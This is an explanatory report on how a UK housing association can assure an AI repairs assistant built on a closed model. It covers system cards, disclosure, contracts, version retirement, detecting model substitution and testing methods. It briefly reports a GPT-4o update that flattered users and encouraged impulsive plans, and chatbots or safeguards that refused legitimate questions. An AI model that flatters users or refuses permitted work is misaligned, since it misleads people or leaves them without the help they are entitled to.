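Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself. Outside testing adds some evidence, but it often covers less than a brief mention suggests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch page, names METR among the evaluators that tested the model before release. A hurried buyer might mistake this for an independent finding that the model is safe.

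METR (2026) describes a preliminary evaluation, under an unpaid agreement, of whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had ten business days of API access for capability tests and used five tasks. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had kept to its own thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

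Cards from different developers are hard to compare. VentureBeat looked at what three developers had published about prompt injection in models from around the start of 2026. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not break down attack success rates by type of agent or number of attempts. Google reported that Gemini 3 had improved on earlier models but gave no absolute rates. A relative figure does not show how often attacks still succeed, since a rate that has halved may have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 60% to 30%.

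### Tests of a service the deployer did not buy

A developer may test a model in one setting and sell it in another. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, than through the API without a system prompt. The chatbot's system prompt contains safety instructions that the API does not supply. The association writes its own system prompt, so the chatbot's results are weak evidence of how its assistant will handle such requests. The association may want to include similar instructions in its prompt.

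A customer may also have more protection than a vendor's test results suggest. Anthropic, for example, tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the general-use configuration, has added safeguards that stop it doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A university that builds a laboratory assistant on Fable needs to know which configuration produced each score, because a safeguard may block legitimate work that Mythos would do.

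The same gap was central to a dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, using questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were out of date or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

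McQue (2026) covered the test for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises that report and gives Anthropic's response. Michael Aciman, a spokesman for the company, said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

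The nonprofit made that comparison internally, so it doesn't settle how Claude treats people who use the chatbot. The argument matters less to a deployer, because it buys the API. API customers either lack protections that chatbot users have, if Anthropic is right, or get the same errors as everyone else, if the nonprofit is right. Aciman also said Anthropic had recently improved Claude.ai's default instructions for handling requests for voting advice, but an application with its own instructions would not inherit that change.

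Anthropic had also tested two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, with more than 600 prompts about the midterms. They started a web search 92% and 95% of the time, respectively. This measures whether the models looked for current information, not whether their answers were right. It also depends on the model having a search tool, which the deployer of an API product usually has to switch on.

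Companies made the same objection in 2024. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a Meta spokesman called an earlier election test "meaningless" because it had used APIs. The journalists answered that developers build apps on those APIs, so voters may be using them without knowing it. Anthropic told Proof News that its election safeguards would reach its chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API controls later, according to *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

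### What an assurer needs and who has it

A deployer can hire an outside firm to do the assurance, but the firm will face the same limits. The UK government's roadmap lists five kinds of information about an AI system that assurers need.

| What the assurer needs | What a customer of a closed model has |
|---|---|
| Requirements that set the boundaries of the system's functions and use | Its own specification and the vendor's usage policy |
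| Inputs and outputs, such as training data and answers to queries | Its own prompts and answers, but only a general description of the training data |
| The algorithm that generated the model, and the model's parameters | Neither |
| Oversight and change management, including monitoring and updates after launch | Its own monitoring, and whatever notices the vendor sends |
| Documents on management and governance | Its own records, and the vendor's published policies and certificates |

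A vendor's description of its training data can be very general. Anthropic describes the data for Opus 5 as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A deployer could not tell from this whether the model had learned much about English housing law.

The government accepts that different assurance services need different access. Some need only documents, so an assurer can do useful work on the association's application without seeing the model. But the roadmap mostly attributes missing information to clients' reluctance to share it, because they worry about confidentiality, put commercial delivery first, don't know the risks or fear handing over too much. A deployer of a closed model may be willing to share but have no information about the model's parameters.

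techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the AI Assurance Consortium, which was launched in June and which BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs with government support. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics for assurers, build a skills framework, and map the data and information that assurers need from their clients. To be much use for closed models, the map will have to distinguish between what the client holds, what it could obtain by contract, and what only the developer can release. The government plans to turn the map into best practice for firms that use assurance services, but that would put no duty on the model's developer.

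One approach in the roadmap would let an evaluator examine the developer's system in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the system's confidential information from being taken away. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted such enclaves. However, the developer has to take part, and a housing association can't arrange that.

### How much developers disclose

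*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they adequately disclose each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, averaged 36. A deployer that wants one of the best-known closed models will therefore probably find that well under half of this information is public.

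The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, before it fell in 2025. The 2025 scores are more dependable than this trend, because Wan and colleagues had changed the indicators substantially, added new companies and gathered the information themselves for six developers that did not prepare reports. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to take part.

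Developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They were more open about test results, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that saw the questions during training can score higher than its ability warrants, and a reader of a system card usually can't rule that out. The association's own test questions are less exposed to this problem, as long as it keeps them private.

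Companies that sell mainly to businesses were more open than those that sell to consumers or to both, and took the top three places. For a simple task, a less famous model with fuller documents may be easier to assure than a stronger one without them.

### What EU law gives a downstream firm

The EU AI Act's documentation duty has applied since August 2025 to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The documents must let firms that build the model into their own AI systems understand what it can and can't do and meet their own obligations under the Act. An annex sets the minimum contents:

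- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date and the means of distribution;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the format of inputs and outputs, and their maximum size;
- the technical means of integrating the model;
- the type and origin of the training data, where applicable, and how the developer curated it.

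The list does not include test results, although a firm could argue that it can't understand a model's limits without some. Developers may also protect trade secrets. The documents are therefore likely to be closer to a product specification than to the evidence a safety officer would want.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025. Signatories agree to publish a contact point, give downstream firms the documentation, and answer requests for further information needed to understand the model, normally within 14 days. The code also calls for much fuller safety reports on the most capable models, but these go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may get a summary at most.

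A UK deployer's right to these documents depends on where it does business. A company in Leeds that sells its AI product in Ireland is a downstream provider under the Act, so it can insist on them. The housing association has tenants only in Leeds and has no such right. But the vendor has to produce the documents for EU customers anyway, so supplying another copy takes little extra work. The association can ask for one through the published contact point or write the requirement into its contract.

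### Questions for the vendor, and terms to seek

A short set of written questions will show a deployer where the published papers stop applying to its own product:

- Which version of the model will answer our requests, and which company runs the servers?
- Which tests in the system card used the service we are buying, with the same filters and settings?
- Which safeguards run on the API by default, which must we switch on, and which exist only in your own chatbot?
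- What results do you have for users and tasks like ours, and from how many cases?
- What can you change without telling us?
- Who can read our prompts, how long do you keep them, and do you train on them?
- Will you send us the documentation that you give to firms in the EU?
- If we report a dangerous answer, who deals with it and how quickly?

The answers to the question about changes should lead to a clause requiring notice of them. The clause should cover filters and default settings as well as the model, and the notice period should be long enough for the deployer to repeat its tests. If the association needs two weeks to run its tests and another week to fix any problems, seven days' notice is too short. Developers commonly announce when they will retire a named version, but a customer may hear nothing about a change to a filter. The short-notice changes reported in finance are a reason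 for concern.

A vendor acting as a data processor must tell its customer, the controller, about a personal data breach without undue delay. That duty does not cover a newly found jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what it should refuse) or a safety filter that stopped working for a week. The deployer has to ask for notice of those separately, with a named contact and a deadline in hours or days.

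Audit rights are easier to get into a contract than to use. Vendors commonly answer a data protection audit request with their existing security reports. Banks must seek wider access and audit rights in their important outsourcing contracts, and the large cloud companies offer banks special terms. These audits can examine security and resilience, but they do not normally cover the training of a model that another company developed. Even METR, a specialist whose work the developer wanted to publish, got only brief API access for its tests, so an ordinary customer should not expect more.

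It is hard to say how many customers obtain any of these terms. Most UK financial firms in the 2026 survey relied on vendor assurance and contracts for third-party systems, but the results do not show what the contracts contained. techUK reports that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, which suggests that many do not yet. A small organisation will probably be offered the standard terms, but may get better ones through a cloud platform or a public-sector purchasing framework, where a bigger buyer has already negotiated.

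Written answers are worth having even when the vendor won't change its terms. However, many contracts include a clause stating that neither side has relied on anything outside the document. If the association's case for using the assistant depends on the vendor's answer about filters, that answer needs to go into a schedule to the contract, because an email from the sales team may have little legal force later.

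## Checking which model is being served and noticing when it changes

A clause requiring notice of changes works only if the vendor knows about them. The housing association's test results describe the model served on the day of the tests, but the API may serve something different under the same name a month later. The first defence is version pinning, which means asking the API for one named, dated version of a model instead of whichever is current. Pinning prevents only some changes.

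| What happens | Does pinning help? | What the deployer may notice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor puts a new version behind a general name | Yes | A sudden change in style or accuracy |
| The company running the servers compresses the model, storing its weights less precisely to save money | No | Often nothing |
| That company sends some requests to a different model, for instance at busy times | No | Uneven quality |
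| A reseller supplies a cheaper model than the one it advertises | No | Mistakes the real model would not make |
| A fault in the servers or software spoils some answers | No | Odd characters, or errors that come and go |
| The vendor retires the version | No | Requests fail from an announced date |

### The life of one pinned version

The government's question-answering chatbot used a pinned model version. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the chatbot's transparency record, gives the model's full identifier as eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0, which is the version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dated 14 May 2025. The team accessed it through Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

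| Date | What happened to this version |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | AWS launched it on Bedrock |
| 7 October 2025 | The government published the GOV.UK Chat record |
| 14 April 2026 | Anthropic announced its retirement, and AWS gave it "Legacy" status |
| 6 May 2026 | GitHub withdrew it from its coding assistant, Copilot |
| 15 June 2026 | Anthropic retired it on the platforms it operates itself |
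| 14 July 2026 | AWS began a period of extended access, when the price may rise |
| 14 October 2026 | AWS ended access, and requests to it began to fail |

A deployer's deadline depends on how it buys access. The June date in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* did not apply to Bedrock customers, who had until the October date in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The version lasted just under 17 months on Bedrock. Copilot users had the least time, even after GitHub postponed its deadline by five days (GitHub, 2026).

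Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It emails customers who use the model through its own API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. For models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days, depending on the model. Even the shorter period is more than twice the association's three weeks of testing and fixing.

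AWS does not move customers to a newer model automatically, so an application stops working if its model is retired before the deployer switches. This is inconvenient, but better for assurance than a silent replacement, because the deployer will notice the failure. AWS may also end a customer's access to a Legacy model after 15 days without use, so a deployer that keeps an old version only for comparison has to keep sending it requests.

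Even while a version is available, its name does not specify everything about the service. The "eu" at the start of the GOV.UK identifier means that AWS can process a request from Ireland in any of six European regions, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* documentation. All six run the same model, though the hardware may differ. Recent Claude models also have names without dates, such as claude-opus-5-5, so a deployer should ask whether the name always refers to one fixed version.

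### Comparing two models by their answers

Because a model's answers vary anyway, one changed answer proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers at once. Their method needs only the text that comes back, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia.
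2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the API, and ten from a reference copy of the model with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character or token.
4. Average these counts for pairs from the API, for pairs from the reference, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each.
5. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers.
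6. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and repeat the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times, to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

Suppose two answers from the API match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two from the reference. If an answer from the API and one from the reference also match at 30% on average, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If they match at only 25%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles produce a distance that large, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester can reasonably conclude that the two sources differ.

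A high p-value is weaker evidence, because the test can miss a real difference. When Gao and colleagues compressed models or added a hidden statistical watermark to their output, the test's median power (its chance of detecting the change) was 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting the mildest compression, but it nearly always detected the substitution of an unrelated model.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024. An endpoint is an address at which a company serves a particular model. The 31 endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four of Meta's open Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

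A company might have compressed the model or handled a setting differently, so that result doesn't show that the eleven services were cheating. It doesn't show that they were worse, either. On a programming task, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

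### Why a closed model has only its own past for comparison

Anyone with suitable hardware can download Llama's weights and generate reference answers. For a closed model, only the vendor can do this, so a customer has to use answers it collected earlier from the same API. The same calculation can then show only whether the service has changed since those answers were collected. If the vendor was already serving a compressed model when the association took its first sample, every later comparison could show no change. The association can't go back and collect that first sample after the service changes, so it should save one on the day the application passes its acceptance tests.

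A company determined to hide a substitution has a good chance of succeeding. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that model equality testing did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied only 20% of the answers. Software trained to distinguish the text of compressed and original models was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name didn't help much either, because a hidden instruction could make it give a different name.

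Ordinary tests can also miss that a model has been compressed. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, one Llama model scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test and its compressed version scored 77.84%. This should partly reassure the association, because a compressed model that answers its repairs questions equally well may serve tenants equally well. But the tests can't show how compression has affected answers to requests they don't include.

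Some processors can provide stronger proof by running a model in a protected area and certifying which software and weights they used. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a small model's throughput by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. Deployers can get this proof only if the provider offers the service.

Honest companies also choose their own settings that change a model's answers, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into picking each word. *API-TAIL* (2026) is a method for detecting partial substitution despite such choices, but the auditor needs the model's weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged a different model 78% of the time, a change in the same model's reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. A deployer might care about a change in reasoning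 effort as much as a substitution, since a model that reasons less may make more mistakes.

### Cheap alarms

Some APIs still return likelihood scores for the next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these scores to monitor 189 endpoints. Every hour they sent the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the scores. They estimated that monitoring one endpoint this way would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

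Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. That is a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints but two on Microsoft Azure's four, so here too the platform can matter as much as the model. Nobody confirmed the changes. When the researchers asked about some earlier ones, two companies did not reply and two would not give details.

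Most APIs do not return these scores. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need them. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always gives the same first token for a given prompt, but for a few prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so the deployer finds such prompts and watches for changes in how often each token appears. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints and found usable prompts on most of them, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

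This method needs control of the temperature, but Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes a temperature setting. Earlier versions already rejected changes to the setting on newer models. Customers of those models have to compare ordinary answers instead.

These alarms signal that something has changed, whether or not the change matters. Their best use is to decide when to rerun the application's own tests.

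### Resellers

A customer who doubts that a reseller is serving the closed model it advertises can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for unofficial services that sell cheap access or evade regional restrictions. The study identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them.

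Eleven of the 24 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. A failed check is strong grounds for suspicion but does not prove which model was running. The study excluded authorised cloud platforms. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. A UK organisation is unlikely to buy from such a service knowingly, but a small software supplier might, so a buyer of a finished product should ask where the supplier gets its access to the model.

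### Changes and faults that vendors have admitted

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. By the company's account, its automated tests and its trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for excessive agreement.

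ChatGPT users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. An API customer that had pinned an earlier dated version would probably have kept the earlier behaviour. A test of factual accuracy can miss this kind of change, so the association might add a conversation in which a tenant smells gas but insists it is nothing, and check that the assistant disagrees.

Pinning a model version would not have prevented three faults that weakened Anthropic's models in August and September 2025. One was a routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of prompt. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, 2025).

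Another fault corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers, according to an unofficial summary, on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, of Anthropic's report. The third fault, a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

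The effect on customers depended on how they reached the model. The corrupted output did not affect other companies' platforms, and the routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so one customer could get repeated bad answers while another, testing at the same moment, saw nothing wrong.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone undetected internally for too long. Claude's quality began to fall in early August, but Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company announced only on 12 September that it had found the causes, and published its full explanation on 17 September.

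Another case followed in spring 2026, after a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026), a technical blog post, describes three causes: changed default settings, a fault in how the software stored earlier work, and a line in the system prompt that lowered a test score by 3%. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full and had released the fixes. The faults also affected Anthropic's kit for building agents, but not the ordinary API, so a deployer using Claude Code or the kit would have been affected whichever version of the model it had chosen.

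### Running the same tests again

The most useful routine check for the association is to rerun its own questions. It measures what tenants would notice, and it needs no special access. The procedure has five parts:

1. Pin the version, and record the system prompt, documents, tools, filters and settings used with it.
2. Fix a set of questions with agreed answers, and keep it private.
3. Run the whole set several times at acceptance and save every answer.
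4. Run it again on a schedule, after any notice from the vendor and before moving to a new version.
5. Decide in advance what size of fall will trigger action, and who will act.

The tests should use a frozen copy of the association's documents. Otherwise a new repairs policy could make correct answers look wrong, and staff would blame the model.

Suppose the assistant gets 90% of 500 questions right in January and 86% of 500 different questions right in February. Even if the model has not changed, one set of questions may happen to be harder. The usual check divides the fall by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference:

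z = 0.04 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.86 × 0.14/500) ≈ 1.95

By convention, a result counts as significant when z exceeds 1.96, which chance alone produces about one time in 20. A fall of four percentage points is therefore at the edge of what 500 questions can detect. With 1,000 questions each month, z rises to about 2.76, and chance would produce a difference that large about six times in 1,000.

The association can do better without writing more questions, by asking the same 500 each time and comparing the results one by one.

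| | Right in February | Wrong in February |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in January** | 420 | 30 |
| **Wrong in January** | 10 | 40 |

The scores are still 90% and 86%, but 460 questions had the same result both times, so they give no sign of a change in either direction. Of the 40 that switched, 30 got worse and 10 got better. If nothing had changed, the switches should have divided about evenly. McNemar's test for this gives z = (30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10), or about 3.16. The fall is now clear, though it was doubtful when the two runs used different questions.

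Pairing helps because it removes the differences in difficulty between questions. The gain depends on the model answering most questions consistently. If January's result for a question did not help predict February's, about 106 questions would switch, z would be 1.94, and pairing would have no benefit.

Comparing results question by question also reveals changes that an average hides. If 20 answers improve and 20 get worse, the score stays the same, but one of the worse answers may be about a gas leak. In their 2025 experiments, Chauvin and colleagues tried a test of this kind, asking each model 100 algebra questions ten times each and comparing the accuracy on every question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.878 at detecting small changes to a model, against 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.915 for their own method. It was the most expensive of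 the three, at $332 a year for one endpoint.

A weekly test with a threshold of 1.96 will raise two or three false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 2.58 cuts that to about one every two years but makes small falls harder to detect. An unusually good first run would also make every later run look worse, so the association should run the set several times at acceptance.

A sensible rule for the repairs assistant might be to repeat the run the same day if z exceeds 2, and to have staff read the changed answers if z exceeds 2.6. If the assistant starts failing a question about a gas, fire or exposed-wiring emergency, a person should look at it at once, whatever the average is.

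Faults like Anthropic's come and go, so the timing of test questions also matters. Asking three questions an hour covers a set of 500 in a week and samples the service at night and at busy times. Checks on live answers can catch some faults sooner. Software can count answers that contain unexpected characters, are unusually short or refuse a routine question, and alert staff when the number jumps.

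When a fall is real, the association should first check its own recent changes, then send the vendor the dates, the version and examples of the changed answers. It may never get an explanation, as Chauvin and colleagues found, so it needs to be able to pass repair requests to staff while it investigates, and to keep doing so if the answers don't recover.

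## Testing the application in its intended use

Rerunning a set of questions reveals a change only if the questions cover what changed. So the housing association first has to choose the questions, agree the right answers and decide who marks the assistant's answers. It also has to judge when tenants can safely try the assistant.

GOV.UK Chat is a well-documented British example of this work. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that runs GOV.UK, built a prototype in July 2023 and officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. The chatbot is a retrieval system that answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other government services. A search finds relevant passages of official guidance, and a model writes an answer from them. GDS uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock and does not train them.

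DSIT's transparency record and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe what happens to a question:

1. Software rejects it if it contains a phone number, email address or card number.
2. The model classifies it, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something that guidance can answer. A first guardrail blocks inappropriate questions.
3. A search compares its meaning with about 700,000 sections of text from roughly 100,000 pages, and favours current, authoritative ones.
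4. Claude writes an answer from the sections found, with links to the pages.
5. A second guardrail, which is another model call, checks the answer for faults such as giving personal advice, and withholds it if it fails.

Any of these steps can go wrong while the others work.

### Deciding what would count as a failure

Testing starts with a short statement of the intended use. The association might write that tenants use the assistant to report repairs and check appointments, in English or Polish. It might add that the assistant does not diagnose faults or promise dates that are not in the diary, and that it passes emergencies to a person. Without such a statement, nobody can tell whether an answer about rent arrears is a success or a failure.

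GDS judged each version of its chatbot against six criteria. The association could use the same six.

| GDS's criterion | What it requires | How the repairs assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Answers strictly follow the guidance found | It gives plumbing tips that are not in the association's documents |
| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It refuses to discuss mould |
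| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches the source | It gives the wrong emergency number |
| Factual completeness | Answers include all necessary details | It says to switch off the boiler but not to report the leak |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It calls the same leak urgent on Monday and routine on Tuesday |
| Reputational safety | The system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It jokes about a tenant's damp |

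GDS wanted each change to improve at least one criterion without harming the others. This matters because a team can easily raise accuracy by making the system refuse hard questions. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, and the chatbot declined to answer several times, however the writer phrased the question. A test that scored only the accuracy of the answers given would not have counted those refusals.

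The criteria do not rank failures by harm, so the deployer has to do that, and it should consider who is harmed. Which? points out that people who act on a wrong tax answer from GOV.UK Chat still owe the tax and may owe a penalty, and that they are unlikely to escape the penalty by blaming the chatbot, because the app repeatedly tells them to check its answers. A deployer that ranked failures by harm to itself would rank this failure too low.

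In the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or intended for release, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model. The organisers focused on applications because most existing work concerned the safety of models, whereas an application has to suit a particular setting and has more parts that can fail.

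Some of the 17 participants in the pilot began with a long list of known AI risks and cut it down, which helped them show regulators why they had left things out. Others began by asking what mattered to the people affected, which was quicker but sometimes left them to justify their choices later. Inaccuracy was the risk participants most often prioritised. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of how people test applications but not of how well the applications worked.

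### Writing the questions and agreeing the answers

Thirteen of the 17 Singapore deployers had serious trouble finding suitable test data. Public question sets were little use for an application that answers from an organisation's own documents. Historical records were better, but staff often had to add the right answers by hand. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks. The association could reasonably start by budgeting the same amount of time.

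The deployer's best source of test cases is probably its own call records, because they preserve the way tenants describe problems. Staff can add rare but serious cases, questions with missing details, and questions the assistant should decline. The test set should also include whole conversations. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a government help page, tells users that clearing earlier messages before changing the subject will make answers more accurate, so a test made only of single questions would overstate the assistant's accuracy.

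An agreed answer is easier to mark if it lists requirements than if it is a model paragraph. For the question "I can smell gas but the hob is off, can someone come tomorrow?", the entry might read:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Must include | Leave the house and ring the national gas emergency line now |
| Must not include | An appointment for tomorrow, or reassurance that it is probably nothing |
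| Must do | Pass the conversation to a member of staff |
| Source | The association's gas safety page, with its date |
| Severity | Emergency |

Two people who know the subject should write these entries separately and compare them. If they disagree, the policy may be unclear, and the association cannot expect the assistant to do better. The association should also withhold part of the set from the people who build the assistant, because they will adjust the instructions until the assistant gets the questions they can see right, and only unseen questions can show whether the improvement is general.

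A model can write test questions in bulk. The largest British example is CitizenQuery-UK, which Majithia, Shinde and colleagues built at the Open Data Institute with American partners and describe in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026). They collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had an open model, Qwen 2.5, write questions and answers from each page for imaginary people who differed in age, income, education and part of the UK. They based the phrasing on real posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, because questions written by models tend to be stiff and full of keywords. After cleaning, they had 22,066 question-and-answer pairs, and they kept a portion private.

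The generated answers are the weakness of this method. Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice, but the scoring treats every other answer as a perfect statement of government guidance. The answers also go out of date when the guidance changes. An association that generated questions this way would still need staff to approve the answer to each important question.

Majithia and colleagues put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four OpenAI models. The models answered without GOV.UK Chat's search, so the results apply to the models, not to a finished service. The typical answer scored well, but scores varied widely. The models declined to answer less than 2% of the time. The Open Data Institute gives examples of the bad answers. One model said that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order. Another told a pregnant woman that she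 could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

The Institute also said that models became less accurate when researchers gave them three example answers to follow. The published scores only partly support this, because six of the 11 models scored lower on average with examples and five scored higher. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the benchmark's questions are now more useful than its rankings. A public body could run the questions through its own application, but they would not test the housing association's diary or repairs policy.

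### Testing the parts before the whole

Suppose the association tests 100 questions and the assistant gets 16 wrong. Staff then check what the search found for each wrong answer. In 12 cases the search missed the right passage, and in the other four the model had the right passage but misread it. A better model would fix at most about four of these errors, while fixing the search might prevent the other 12.

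GDS tested its components separately for this reason. It measured the search and the question classifier by precision, the share of selected items that were correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the system selected. If the guidance contains four relevant passages and the search returns five passages, two of them relevant, precision is 40% and recall is 50%. Low recall usually does more harm in the search, because the model cannot use a passage it never receives.

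Changi General Hospital's project in the Singapore pilot took this further. The hospital had an application that read colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommended, from American guidelines, when the patient should next have an examination. The testing firm SoftServe could have compared only the final summary with a doctor's. It added two checks:

1. It compared the facts the model had extracted, such as the number of polyps, with the facts a doctor had identified.
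2. It ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree in ordinary code and compared the result with the expected recommendation.

The extra checks show whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or from misapplying the guideline. They also reflect how serious each error is, which a general score for summaries might not. If that score weighted all facts equally, a summary with nine facts right and the polyp count wrong would score 90%, even though the wrong count could change the patient's care. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) adds that the application can send low-confidence cases to a person. This helps only if low-confidence cases are more likely to contain errors, which the hospital would also have to test.

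Components that work well separately can still combine badly, so the whole application needs its own test with the live settings, documents and guardrails in place. A guardrail that blocks every harmful sentence on a test list may also block correct answers about bleach in the finished product.

### Marking by people and by machine

Experts are the most trusted graders, but they are slow and expensive. Software can check fixed facts, such as whether an answer contains the right phone number. For free text, many testers ask another language model to grade the answer against a written standard, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. In Singapore, 14 projects used either human reviewers or automated judges and 13 used the other, but the report's text and table are inconsistent about which was which.

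A judge can measure the wrong thing. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source documents support every statement in an answer, or only that they contradict none of them. If the assistant promises an engineer within two hours and the documents do not mention a time, the promise fails the first test but passes the second. The judge's instructions have to specify which test applies.

CitizenQuery-UK's scoring shows another danger. A model splits each answer into separate claims, and a judge decides whether the official answer supports each one. The score combines precision with recall. If the official answer contains four facts and the tested model makes five claims, three of them supported, precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The combined score, known as F1, is:

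2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

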